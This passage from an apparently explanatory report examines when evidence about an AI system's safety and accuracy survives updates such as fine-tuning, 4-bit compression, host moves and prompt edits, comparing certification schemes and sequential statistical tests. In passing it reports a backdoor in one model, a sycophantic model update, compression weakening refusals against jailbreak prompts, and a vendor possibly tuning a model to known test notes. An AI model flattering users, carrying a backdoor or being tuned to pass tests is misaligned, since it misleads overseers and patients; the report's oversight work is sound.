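Two of Paramkusham's other results should make a buyer careful. Mixing safety examples into the training data was meant as a precaution, but it raised the share of harmful requests answered by 9.6 percentage points on average. An early version of the scoring software also wrongly showed a collapse in one model's safety, because it looked for phrases such as "I can't" and missed them when the model used a curly apostrophe.

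Repeating the training doesn't guarantee the same safety results either. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that safety results varied surprisingly widely after seemingly inconsequential changes to the fine-tuning setup. Even if the vendor retrains with the same recipe and notes, the hospital should treat the result as an untested model.

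### Compression

The vendor also compressed the local edition to 4 bits per weight. The evidence suggests that compression usually reduces accuracy only slightly. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) summarises over 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models by Kurtic and colleagues. Models in one 8-bit format lost no measurable accuracy, those in another lost 1–3%, and models with 4-bit weights were often about as accurate as the 8-bit versions. *Sable* (2026) compared two large Qwen3 models with their 8-bit versions on a general knowledge test and a set of arithmetic problems, and every score stayed within 0.6 points of the original. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) reports larger losses for smaller models and harder reasoning tasks.

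But an implementation can fail badly whatever the number of bits. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested models on finding information in patients' records, a task much like the hospital's. Llama 3.1 70B got 95.3% right in its original form and 92.1% in 4 bits, but only 65.1% in 8 bits, which should change the model less. A related model fell from 94.8% to 11.2%. Choosing by the number of bits in a bill of materials would therefore have led to the wrong version.

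Safety properties vary more than accuracy does. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and compression format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine combinations, text quality held steady or improved while refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, both 4-bit methods. Formats with 5 or more bits changed refusals by less than 3 points.

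Kaya (2026) found the opposite shift in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* The original Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of 400 prompts written to get around its refusals, and a 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests worded in the same style, so the change isn't simply a safety improvement. In Kadadekar's study, the same model's refusal rate fell 21 to 23 points after compression with AWQ or GPTQ. The two studies used different compression methods and prompts, so their results don't contradict each other, but a buyer couldn't have predicted either result from the other.

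Kaya also tested whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. Random errors as large as the real rounding errors moved the models by up to several points in either direction, averaging near zero. Scaling the real errors up or down changed behaviour almost in proportion. So the effect came from the particular pattern of rounding. Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, didn't shift the model's refusals, and the 8-bit copy showed no significant change either.

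Averages over several models can hide changes in individual models. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) measured how often small models refused 250 harmless questions. The average refusal rate was 18.6% before compression and 19.1% after compression to 4 bits. But at 4 bits, one Qwen model refused 22.4 percentage points more often, another refused 15.2 points less often, and two other models also changed significantly. No change at 8 bits was significant.

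A model that refuses too much is also dangerous for the psychiatric unit because, like an over-strict filter, it could leave an overdose out of a summary. The hospital should ask for tests of the exact file it runs, and a change of compression preset should count as a material change. Moving from the original weights to 8 bits is less worrying, provided somebody runs a short accuracy test to catch a broken implementation.

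### The same model on a different host

A vendor that moves its product to a cheaper host can keep the model's name and still get different answers, as the audits of open-model hosts showed. Besides compression, *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists added safety layers and input length limits among the differences between hosts. Moonshot AI found such differences widespread among hosts of its Kimi models. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, users kept reporting strange benchmark scores after the release of Kimi K2 Thinking. Many had used the wrong settings for choosing words, so Moonshot locked those settings on its own service, but large differences remained between its service and other hosts.

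Serving software alone can cause such a difference. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a developer's attempt to run Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used serving program. On Moonshot's service, the model had made 1,286 calls to outside tools without a formatting error. The developer called the results from vLLM's default setup "broken".

Moonshot now publishes a set of tests for hosts, which takes about 15 hours to run on two large servers. One test requires very long answers, because short benchmarks can miss compression damage and memory faults. Some of the laboratory's test notes should likewise be as long as the longest patient files, or a host whose input limit is too low for those files might pass.

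### What a digest or a version name would reveal

The table applies these kinds of change to the hospital's two editions, on the assumption that the hospital keeps a digest of every file the local edition loads.

| Change | Hosted edition | Local edition |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer retrains it | Version name, if the provider issues a new one; otherwise neither | Digest, once the vendor ships a file built on the new model |
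| The vendor fine-tunes the model or adds an adapter | Doesn't arise, because the vendor uses the provider's model as it is | Digest |
| Somebody compresses the weights differently | Neither | Digest |
| The vendor edits its system prompt | Digest, if the vendor signs each version of the text | Digest |
| The provider edits its own prompt or filters | Neither | Doesn't arise |
| A default setting changes, such as reasoning effort | Neither | Digest, if the setting is in a recorded file |
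| Serving software changes | Neither | Digest of the software; the weights' digest stays the same |
| Hardware changes | Neither | Neither |
| The vendor moves to another host | Neither | Doesn't arise, because the hospital runs the server |

If the provider has a backend fingerprint, it changes too often to fill the gaps in the hosted column. The vendor can close one gap by sending every setting it can with each request, so that new defaults for those settings have no effect. For the other gaps, the hospital depends on notice from the vendor and on repeated tests.

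The hospital can also learn about bad summaries from its doctors. Tech Trenches points out that users noticed both of Anthropic's declines before the company's tests detected them. The hospital should give doctors a quick way to report a bad summary and record the time of each report, because Anthropic had trouble connecting the complaints it received in 2025 to any particular change.

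## Deciding which evidence survives an update

When the hospital learns of a change, its folder of evidence still describes the system as it was before. The hospital can throw out all of the evidence, keep all of it, or throw out only the evidence that the change affects.

Discarding all evidence after every update can require more testing than there is time for. Suppose, in the invented example, that in one year the provider patches its serving software 20 times and replaces the model twice, and the vendor fine-tunes the model once. The laboratory needs four weeks for a full test, so retesting after all 23 updates would take 92 weeks. The hospital would have to use the assistant without valid evidence for most of the year, or refuse updates that include security fixes.

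Strict rules can also push suppliers away from the customers those rules protect. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, used to require providers to ask permission before making a significant change. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) calls this requirement one of the largest historical incentives for companies to build separate government versions of their services.

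Keeping all the evidence after an update takes no work at first. But the hospital may continue to quote 3 omissions in 500 after the provider has reassigned the model's name to a different model, as Google did with several Gemini names this autumn.

Discarding evidence in proportion to the change takes less work than discarding all of it and is safer than keeping all of it. But somebody has to judge what the change affects, and that judgement can be wrong, as Anthropic found with its 100-word limit on Claude Code's answers.

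### What certification schemes do when a product changes

Regulators and certifiers in other fields also handle products that change after approval. Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, and countries in its recognition arrangement accept one another's certificates. FedRAMP lets many agencies reuse one approval of a cloud service. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medical devices, and the EU AI Act will require assessments of high-risk AI systems. All four void evidence in proportion to the change, but they differ in who decides how much to void.

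| Scheme | Who decides | Test | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | The national authority that issued the certificate, using the developer's analysis | Does the change affect security assurance enough that an independent evaluator must repeat work? | The certificate covers the new version only after the authority agrees |
| FedRAMP | The provider, which must keep records for FedRAMP to inspect | Does the change alter the service's risks or what customers have to do? | Notice 30 business days before the largest changes, up to 10 business days after middling ones, and none for routine ones |
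| FDA change control plan | The FDA reviews the plan once, and the manufacturer then applies it | Is the change in the plan, and did the device pass the plan's tests? | As soon as the device passes |
| EU AI Act | The system's provider in the first instance | Was the change unplanned, and does it affect compliance? Or does it alter the system's intended purpose? | A new assessment for each substantial modification, once the duties apply |

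### Common Criteria: minor and major changes

Under Common Criteria, the developer first lists everything that differs from the certified version. It then marks which of the evidence it gave the evaluators, such as the specification, design, user guidance, tests and vulnerability analysis, is affected by each change. The result is an impact analysis report, which the certification authority uses to decide whether the change is minor or major. *Assurance Continuity* (2025), from the Swedish certification body CSEC, describes the purpose of this process as extending a certificate to an updated product without a full new certification.

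Under the 2021 edition of *Assurance Continuity*, published by the standard's development board (CCDB), if the change is minor, the authority adds the new version to the certificate's listing and publishes a report of what changed. If it is major, an independent evaluator examines the new version, reusing any earlier results that still apply, and the authority issues a new certificate. Later changes are measured against that version. The current edition of the rules dates from February 2024.

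Several of the rules would be useful to a buyer of AI:

- The size of a change doesn't determine its effect. A change to many parts of a product may leave its assurance intact, and a tiny one may have far-reaching effects.
- A bug fix can be minor or major, because nobody can predict how far it will reach.
- Several minor changes can together amount to a major one.
- A developer can generally add minor changes for up to two years after certification, although a national authority may shorten or lengthen that period. In Japan, an approved minor change doesn't extend the certificate's own validity period, according to IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance*.

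A product can also become less secure without changing, because attackers learn new methods. Common Criteria handles this separately through re-assessment, in which the original evaluation facility tests the same product against current attacks. If the product fails and the certificate's holder keeps the report private, the authority archives the certificate. If the holder publishes the report, the certificate keeps its dates, but buyers can see the lower level the product reached. The backdoor in Larkspur 8B would call for this kind of test, because the local edition's file hadn't changed when the researcher announced the backdoor.

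### FedRAMP: notice instead of permission

Under FedRAMP's older process, agency officials had to review every significant change except routine recurring ones. The new rules, set out in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), have been optional since 4 July 2026 and become mandatory for services that already hold an approval on 1 January 2027, with a grace period. Providers sort their own changes into types:

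- Routine recurring changes, such as ordinary patches and added capacity, need no formal notice.
- Adaptive changes, such as larger feature improvements, need a notice within 10 business days after the provider finishes them.
- Transformative changes, such as replacing a critical supplier that handles much of the data, need notice of the initial plan at least 30 business days ahead and of the final plan at least 10 ahead. The provider reports again after finishing the change and after checking it.
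- A change to the service's certification class falls outside these rules and needs a new assessment.

In an emergency, the provider can make any change and send the notices afterwards. The hospital might seek a similar arrangement for urgent fixes.

Each notice must include the reason for the change, its effect on customers, a copy of the impact analysis, and the approver's name. The hospital could copy that list into its contract. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that providers must report every quarter on transformative changes, incidents and accepted vulnerabilities.

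The rules classify adding a model to an already approved AI service as an adaptive change, provided the addition doesn't expose government data to new services. Adding an AI feature that uses the data in a new way, such as training on it, is a transformative change.

If the hospital's provider followed these rules and classified a model replacement as an adaptive change, the notice could arrive two weeks after the replacement. At 1,000 summaries a day, doctors could have read 14,000 summaries from an untested model by then. Even a transformative change requires only 30 business days' notice, or about six weeks, but the vendor, laboratory and safety committee need nine weeks in total.

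FedRAMP's categories are reasonable for their purpose, which is to keep government data secure. But a new model that runs on the same servers with the same access controls may pose no new security risk and still leave out more allergies than the old one.

### FDA: agreeing on changes before they happen

A manufacturer normally has to go back to the FDA before making certain changes to an approved device, but a predetermined change control plan lets it get some of them approved in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a planned change needs no further application if it is consistent with the plan and the device remains safe and effective. The plan can also include performance requirements and a duty to notify users.

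FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the agency's current, non-binding guidance for AI software. A plan contains a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The guidance also covers which modifications still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

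If the FDA regulated the hospital's local edition as a device, the vendor's plan might allow it to retrain the model every quarter on new sample notes, without changing what the model is for. The plan would name the test notes in advance and allow the new file to omit an allergy or current medicine in at most 5 of 500 summaries. The vendor could ship the June file that day if 4 summaries had such omissions, but would have to keep the old file if 7 did. The plan wouldn't cover a change that had the assistant start recommending doses, however well the new file did on the test.

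### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change, made after a system goes on the market or into service, that the provider didn't foresee or plan in its initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which it was assessed. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if only its current user continues to use it.

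Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation at the first assessment are not substantial modifications. This exception resembles the FDA's plan. Under Article 25, anyone else who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, so a hospital that retrained its assistant could take on those duties.

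These duties do not bind high-risk systems yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The later date could apply to the hospital's assistant if EU law treats it as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

### How well these schemes fit language models

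All four schemes work best when a developer can describe a change and bound its effects before making it. An engineer who alters the login code in ordinary software can usually list the functions that call it and the tests that exercise it. Developers can't make a similar list for a language model, because retraining changes many weights at once and nobody has documented how particular weights relate to errors such as missed allergies.

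An impact analysis in the Common Criteria style would therefore be hard to do for new weights. The warning in CCDB's rules about minor changes that add up fits OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update well, but it provides no way to detect such a case beforehand. An authority would probably have to treat every new set of weights as a major change.

The AI Act has a similar difficulty. The provider may have to test the system to find out whether it needs an assessment, because the effect of an unplanned change on compliance is often clear only after testing. The vendor could document that it will move to the provider's next model, but it couldn't describe how that model will behave. It is unclear whether this would count as a change determined in advance, particularly since the exception is for systems that continue to learn.

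The FDA's approach fits better because it relies less on predicting what a change will do. The plan sets the test and the pass mark before the change, and the manufacturer runs the test afterwards. However, a plan protects patients only against the failures it tests for. For example, a test of medical knowledge alone wouldn't detect that a model refuses fewer requests, which medical fine-tuning can make happen.

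The other weakness is that a manufacturer can plan only the changes it controls. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, by the consultancy Innolitics, reports that the FDA is asking separately about updates to another company's foundation model, because that company may trigger the change. The discussion paper also considers retesting modified devices on the capabilities tested before approval. In a paper on generative AI, the FDA notes that developers typically can't know everything in the datasets they train on, which makes it harder to predict what a retrained model will learn.

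Ordinary software isn't fully predictable either, which the Common Criteria rule on bug fixes takes into account, so the difference is one of degree. A developer can combine tracing with tests for a conventional program, but has to rely almost entirely on tests for a language model.

### Audit findings that lapse

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding should state the conditions under which it remains valid, such as the model version, the safety configuration and the route by which users reach the model. The finding should also state which changes are material. If a condition fails, the certificate automatically loses its status or drops to a lower one until somebody reviews it. Developers would tell auditors about planned changes, and auditors would try not to overreact to small ones.

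In the invented example, the laboratory could have attached these conditions to its March report:

- the vendor's requests still go to the same dated model name, and the provider has announced no change behind it;
- the digest of the vendor's system prompt matches the one in the report;
- the vendor's monitor has raised no alarm since March;
- the notes are in English and no longer than the longest test note;
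- the date is before 15 January, the earliest date on which the provider might retire the model.

The hospital's software could check most of these every day. It couldn't detect changes the provider didn't announce, so the report might stay in force after it should have lapsed. The monitor is there to reduce that risk.

How long a report stays valid depends heavily on the condition chosen. If the laboratory had required OpenAI's system fingerprint to stay the same, the report would have lapsed almost at once, because the fingerprint changes so often. A report that depended on tracking log probabilities would lapse roughly once a year, which a laboratory could keep up with.

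Brundage and colleagues recommend matching how often each claim is checked to how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs and releases when they happen, and use automated monitoring for settings and live behaviour. They cite precedents in information security, where certified organisations must correct weaknesses as conditions change, and in aviation, where an organisation that no longer meets the requirements has to seek an amendment to its approval. Findings would lapse automatically under their proposal, but they acknowledge that AI has no agreed threshold for re-certification comparable to materiality in financial auditing, so people would still have to decide which changes make a finding lapse.

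### The Evidence Validity Register

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, includes a more detailed way to decide which evidence survives an update. Its Evidence Validity Register lists every item of evidence that a deployment decision relies on. Each entry records the claim, the tests behind it, the exact configuration tested, an owner, a review date and the events that should trigger a new review. It also records which components the evidence depends on and whether each dependency is critical, relevant or peripheral.

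When a component changes, the response depends on the size of the change and the declared dependency. Srivastava suggests these defaults, which an organisation can tighten:

| Dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means the evidence can't be used for new decisions until the test is repeated, although it can support the existing approval until a stated deadline. "Invalid" means the evidence no longer supports the claim. Under the retest rule, the hospital could keep using the assistant at its main sites for the four weeks the laboratory needs, but it couldn't extend the assistant to the emergency department in the meantime.

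Srivastava's worked example is an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. He tests four items of evidence against four changes: a prompt patch, a minor change to a control on account data, a minor model update and a major model update. Of the 16 pairs of evidence and change, 10 require no action, two need a review, three need a retest, and one makes the evidence invalid. The review work therefore depends more on what each item declares than on the number of changes.

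The result depends on the quality of the declarations. In the refund example, the patch to the prompt leaves all the evidence intact because the prompt isn't declared critical to any item. Anthropic's 100-word limit was also a small edit to a prompt, so the hospital should declare the vendor's prompt critical to the laboratory's result. The provider of a hosted model usually decides whether a change is a patch, a minor change or a major one, but it has an interest in choosing the smallest label and doesn't know how the hospital uses the model.

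Srivastava's rules guard against some of these mistakes. Evidence that declares no dependencies needs a retest after anything larger than a patch, so leaving the field blank doesn't avoid that retest. An approval can't outlast the evidence it depends on. If that evidence fails, the person responsible has to reconsider the approval, because the register doesn't make the decision. The register also doesn't account for patches accumulating, so each organisation needs to set its own limit.

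The organisation must set the highest acceptable failure rate before testing, and the test supports the claim only if the upper confidence limit on the failure rate is at or below that maximum. The laboratory's March test found 3 omissions in 500, a rate of 0.6%, but the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 1.5%, so the test would support a maximum of 2% but not one of 1%.

This affects how much a quick check after an update can prove. If a test of n notes finds no omissions, the 95% upper limit on the omission rate is

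1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a 50-note check finds no omissions, the 95% upper confidence bound on the omission rate is 5.8%. To support a limit of 2%, the laboratory would need 149 notes without an omission. A 50-note check can catch a badly broken update, but it can't replace the March result.

Srivastava states that nobody has validated the method. The register exists in software only as a demonstration script, and he lists whether teams could maintain it at an acceptable cost among the questions for future testing. The default table is best seen as a reasonable starting point for discussion between the hospital and its vendor.

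### What a retest can reuse

In July 2026, Reynolds argued in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that frequent model releases don't require evaluators to repeat every part of an evaluation. The paper is about projectibility, or whether results on observed cases justify a particular claim about unobserved ones. A claim about a deployed system usually rests on a chain of such inferences, for example from test questions to real work, from a draft to a reviewed document, and from this year's version to next year's. After an update, evaluators need to recheck only the inferences whose object, conditions or assumptions the update changed.

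Evaluators can often reuse the definition of the task, the rules for which cases count, the reference answers, the scoring procedure and evidence about unchanged parts of the workflow. When the model changes materially, they need new evidence about its outputs. The laboratory could keep its 500 notes, its list of the allergies and medicines in each note, and its marking instructions. If 300 of the 400 hours spent on the March test went into preparing these, each repeat would take 100 hours. The laboratory should occasionally replace some of the notes, because a vendor that learned which notes it used could tune the model to them.

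Reynolds also gives a reason to be careful about reusing evidence for the parts that haven't changed. Suppose the hospital ran a trial in June, in which doctors checked the assistant's summaries against the original notes and caught 90% of the omissions. The provider then replaces the model. The 90% may not hold for the new model, even though the doctors and their instructions haven't changed, so combining it with a new laboratory result could be misleading.

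Let M be the model version, D whether the draft summary has an omission, and F whether an omission remains after the doctor's check. Adapting Reynolds's formula to the hospital gives

P(F | M) = Σ_d P(F | D = d, M) · P(D = d | M)

The new laboratory test estimates P(D | M), the rate of omissions in drafts. The June trial estimated P(F | D), the share of omissions that doctors miss, for the old model. The formula uses P(F | D, M), the same share for the new model. The hospital can use the old figure only if the model version doesn't affect how often doctors miss an omission.

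An update could easily change how many omissions doctors catch. If the old model left a visible gap where a medicine should be, doctors would catch nine in ten omissions. If the new one writes a smooth, complete-looking list with one medicine missing, they may catch only half. If both models omit something in 0.6% of drafts, they would get the same laboratory score, but omissions would remain in 6 of every 10,000 checked summaries with the old model and 30 with the new one.

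In Reynolds's own example, also with invented figures, lawyers review an assistant's research memos. Review cut the number of defective memos from 38 to 1 in 200 on one type of request, but only from 52 to 18 on another. The same lawyers with the same review instructions can thus be far less effective when the errors are of a different kind.

An unchanged total can also hide changes in individual results. Reynolds cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the average score typically moved by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points on average. If the laboratory finds 3 omissions in March and 3 after an update, they may be in six different notes. It should save the result for each note so that it can check whether the omissions are in the same ones.

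How much to retest should depend on the stakes, the breadth of the claim and how much the provider has revealed about the change. Reynolds concludes that if the provider won't let customers stay on a fixed version and won't explain what it changed, the buyer should approve a narrower use or attach conditions. He accepts that rapid turnover will sometimes make a use impractical. The hospital loses something when that happens, but the inconvenience of retesting doesn't make an old test result evidence about a new model.

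### Five pieces of evidence, three updates

The table applies these ideas to the hosted edition. The vendor has so far used the provider's model unmodified. The last column covers a hypothetical case in which the vendor pays the provider to fine-tune a private copy on the vendor's sample notes. Everything here is invented.

| Evidence | Provider patches its serving software | Provider replaces the weights | Vendor fine-tunes the model |
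|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's result, 3 omissions in 500 | Review: the weights are the same, but server faults can degrade answers. Compare new answers with the saved ones | Retest: a different model writes the summaries | Retest: the vendor's aim is to change the summaries |
| June trial of doctors' checks | Keep, unless the answers have shifted | Retest: the new model's omissions may be harder to spot | Retest: smoother summaries may hide omissions better |
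| Provider's safety evaluation | Keep, unless the answers have shifted | Retest: ask the provider for an evaluation of the new version | Retest: the provider tested the model before this training, which can weaken refusals |
| Vendor's SOC 2 report | Keep: it covers the vendor's controls | Keep: the vendor's controls are the same | Review: the audit may not have covered how the vendor handles training data |
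| Bill of materials | Keep: it lists the vendor's product and not the provider's servers | Review: ask for a new list with the new model version | Review: ask for a new list with the training data and the parent model |

Five of the 15 combinations let the hospital keep its evidence, four need a review, and six need a new test. Over the year described at the start of this section, the laboratory would run three full tests, taking 12 weeks instead of 92, and would check saved prompts after each of the 20 patches. The hospital also has to repeat the doctors' trial three times. It could save some of that work by first looking at the omissions in the laboratory's retest. If doctors missed the same kind of omission in June, the hospital already knows that their check won't be enough.

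These savings depend on the hospital knowing what happened. If the vendor's monitor raises an alarm and the provider won't explain it, the hospital should follow the column for new weights. It should also limit the number of patches it accepts on review alone, for example by requiring a full laboratory test after ten such patches in a row.

"Keep" means only that this update gives no reason to discard the evidence, which can still go out of date. The vendor's SOC 2 report covers a period that ended on 31 January, so by November it is ten months old even if the model hasn't changed.

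The vendor will probably object to the last column. If it fine-tuned the model only to expand psychiatric abbreviations, it may argue that summaries for surgical patients haven't changed and that the hospital should keep its evidence for them. The hospital shouldn't take the vendor's word for this, but the vendor could support its claim with statistical proof that the change stayed within the limits it declared.

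## Testing that an update stayed within its declared scope

The vendor could support its claim about surgical patients without a laboratory. Suppose the assistant in the invented example also fills in an allergy box for each note with "yes", "no" or "not recorded", so software can compare the answers from before and after the update. The vendor wants to show that fine-tuning on psychiatric abbreviations doesn't change the answers for notes without those abbreviations.

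*Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) presents a test of whether a language model's update stayed within its declared scope. The EU AI Act and the FDA accept some changes that a developer declared in advance, but Usama and Qadir know of no earlier method for showing this for a language model.

### Declaring the scope and counting changes

Applied to the hospital's assistant, the test has five steps:

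1. Before training, the vendor writes down the declared scope, the set of inputs on which the update may change behaviour. Here it is every note that contains an abbreviation from a fixed list. The vendor publishes a digest of this text.
2. The vendor has the model fine-tuned.
3. Software runs the old and new models on the same random sample of ordinary notes. Nobody marks the answers, because the test only compares the two models.
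4. The software sets aside the notes inside the scope and counts how many of the others got a different answer in the box.
5. As the notes come in, it recomputes an upper bound on the true rate of such changes. The update passes when the bound falls to the agreed tolerance.

Let E be the declared scope, and let d₀(x) and d₁(x) be the old and new models' decisions on input x. The leakage is

λ = P(d₀(x) ≠ d₁(x) | x ∉ E)

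If 910 of 1,000 sampled notes are outside the scope and the box changes on nine of them, the estimated leakage is 9/910, or about 1%. Every change counts as leakage, including a correction of an old mistake.

The vendor has to commit to the scope before training starts, because afterwards it could draw the scope around whatever had changed and report no leakage. It should send a digest of the scope to the hospital or enter it in a public log before then, since a digest alone doesn't show when it was made. The vendor must also report what share of notes the scope covers, because a scope that covered every note would have no leakage.

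The published text should also include the tolerance. Usama and Qadir left it out of theirs, so they had to use a stricter error rate to allow for four possible tolerances. They also divided the error rate among the four candidate versions of each update, because a developer who tests several versions and ships the best has several chances to pass by luck.

A rule that software can apply defines a scope better than a written description does. When Usama and Qadir had a language model judge which inputs matched a written scope, it identified only 63–77% of the inputs that did.

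### Why a limit on total change can't pass a useful update

It would be simpler to limit how often the new model disagrees with the old one on all inputs. But a useful update is supposed to change some decisions. If m is the share of inputs inside the scope and λᵢₙ is the share of those on which the decision changes, the total share of changed decisions is

φ = m·λᵢₙ + (1 − m)·λ

In one of Usama and Qadir's updates, the scope covered 8.9% of the traffic, and the update changed 23.7% of the decisions there. Those changes alone are 2.1% of all decisions (0.089 × 0.237), so the update would exceed a 2% limit on total change even if it had changed nothing outside its scope.

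Raising the limit to 5% would let the update pass, but would also let through an update that changed no decisions inside its scope and 5.5% of decisions outside it. Model equality tests would reject every useful update.

### Why repeated looks need a special test

The hospital and the vendor don't want to fix the number of notes in advance, because a well-contained update should pass after a few hundred, while a doubtful one may need thousands. It makes sense to check the result every few notes and stop as soon as the update passes.

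An ordinary statistical test doesn't allow this, because its 5% error rate assumes one look at a sample whose size was fixed beforehand. Suppose an update's true leakage is exactly 2%. After 300 notes the software should have found about six changes, but by chance it may have found only one. A single look is unlikely to fall on such a low count, but with thousands of looks, any one of them can end the test in the vendor's favour.

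Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, describe the same problem in website experiments. Someone who stops an ordinary test at the first significant result will, given enough data, always find an effect, even when none exists. Usama and Qadir simulated updates with exactly 2% leakage and checked each one after every five inputs, up to 20,000 inputs. An ordinary bound with a nominal 5% error rate wrongly passed 33% of the updates.

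Their test instead works like a series of bets. To test the hypothesis that leakage is at least 2%, the tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each note that the box won't change, at odds that would be fair if leakage were exactly 2%. In a fair game, the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter when the tester stops. If leakage is above 2%, the bets are worse than fair and the chance is smaller. So if the stake reaches 20, the tester can reject the hypothesis with a 5% error rate.

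### How many notes the test takes

With a 2% tolerance and a 5% error rate, a tester who bets the whole stake on every note multiplies it by 1/0.98 each time the box doesn't change outside the scope. If the box never does, the stake reaches 20 times its starting value after 149 notes, the same number as for the laboratory's 2% limit on omissions. A single change outside the scope would reduce the stake to zero.

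Usama and Qadir therefore split the stake, putting half on zero leakage and dividing the rest among nine rates from 0.2% to 1.8%. The first half alone would reach 20 after 183 notes, when 0.5/0.98ᵗ ≥ 20. The other bets also grow, so the update passes after 172.

This version works only for a tolerance fixed in advance. A more general bound spreads the stake evenly over every possible rate. After t notes with S changes, it computes for each possible leakage p

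M(p) = B(1 + S, 1 + t − S) / (pˢ(1 − p)ᵗ⁻ˢ)

where B is the beta function, a standard function in probability. The upper bound is the largest p for which M(p) is still below 20. If there are no changes, the update passes at 2% when (t + 1) × 0.98ᵗ ≤ 0.05, which first happens at 451 notes. The extra notes buy flexibility, because the tester can read off a valid bound for any tolerance, including one chosen after seeing the data.

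Most real updates change something outside their scope. The test needs more inputs when this leakage is closer to the tolerance. The table shows median sample sizes from the simulation, which checked after every five inputs.

| True leakage | General bound | Test with a fixed 2% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 455 | 175 |
| 0.5% | 910 | 385 |
| 1% | 2,340 | 1,070 |
| 1.5% | 10,350 | 5,310 |
| 2%, which should fail | Wrongly passed 0.05% of the time | Wrongly passed 3.3% of the time |

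The hospital produces 1,000 summaries a day, so an update with no leakage could pass the test with a few hours of notes, and one with 1.5% leakage would need about six days' worth.

### Twelve updates in a year

A vendor that updates the model every month could pass this test each time and still end up with a very different model. Let ℓₜ be the share of all inputs on which update t changes the decision outside its own scope. Usama and Qadir prove that after T updates

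P(d₀(x) ≠ d_T(x), x outside every declared scope) ≤ ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T

Twelve updates, each limited to 2% drift, allow up to 24% cumulative drift outside all the declared scopes. The total reaches 24% only if every update changes different inputs and no later update reverses an earlier change. After about 50 updates, the bound would be 100% and no longer limit the drift.

The error rates add up too. To keep the chance of any wrong bound in the whole series below 5%, each test uses a smaller error rate than the last, 6 × 5%/(π²t²) for update t. With the general bound and no changes, the first update would need 479 notes and the twelfth 747. Each test also needs fresh notes. If the vendor uses a test to choose what to ship, later models depend on the notes in that test, and testing them on the same notes would make them look better than they are.

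Usama and Qadir applied four successive updates to each of two models. Outside all the scopes, ordinary training moved one model's decisions by 19.0% and the other's by 41.1%. With the training remedy described below, drift was 4.3% and 5.8%. Adding up the bounds for each remedied update gave 12.0% and 17.6%, while comparing the last model directly with the first gave 5.2% and 6.8%.

A buyer should therefore ask for the direct comparison, which needs either the original model or its saved answers to the same notes.

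A second way to stop drift from adding up is to test each version against a fixed standard instead of its predecessor. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, do this for AI systems that decide, for example, whether two drug products are equivalent. They run every new version on freshly simulated cases where the right answer is "no" and count the wrong approvals. A shrinking error rate, like the one above, keeps the chance of ever deploying a bad version below 0.5%, however many updates there are. In two examples with a 5% limit on wrong approvals, unchecked updates raised the rate to 9.8% and 18.3%, while checked updates kept it at or below 4.5%. The method needs cases with known answers, so for the hospital it would be more like the laboratory's work than a comparison of unmarked notes.

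### How far real updates leaked

Usama and Qadir also measured how well ordinary updates stay inside their scopes. They tested open models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains, including medicine, law and news, and counted the answer option the model preferred as its decision. Changing only the batch size altered 0.7% of decisions for one of the two main models and 0.9% for the other, so no test of these decisions could certify leakage much below 1%.

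Three updates to a model had declared scopes of medical questions, legal questions and news classification. The first two trained the model on questions in their scopes, and the third taught it to file science and technology news under business. Only about 7% to 36% of the decisions these updates changed were inside their scopes.

The table shows one training run of each update on the two main models, and what happened when the researchers added their training remedy.

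| Model and update | Share of changes inside the scope | Leakage | Leakage with the remedy | Intended gain, before → after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical | 33.5% | 9.9% | 3.3% | 2.2 → 2.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B, legal | 24.0% | 9.5% | 2.2% | 8.1 → 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, news rule | 9.7% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 82.7 → 84.3 |
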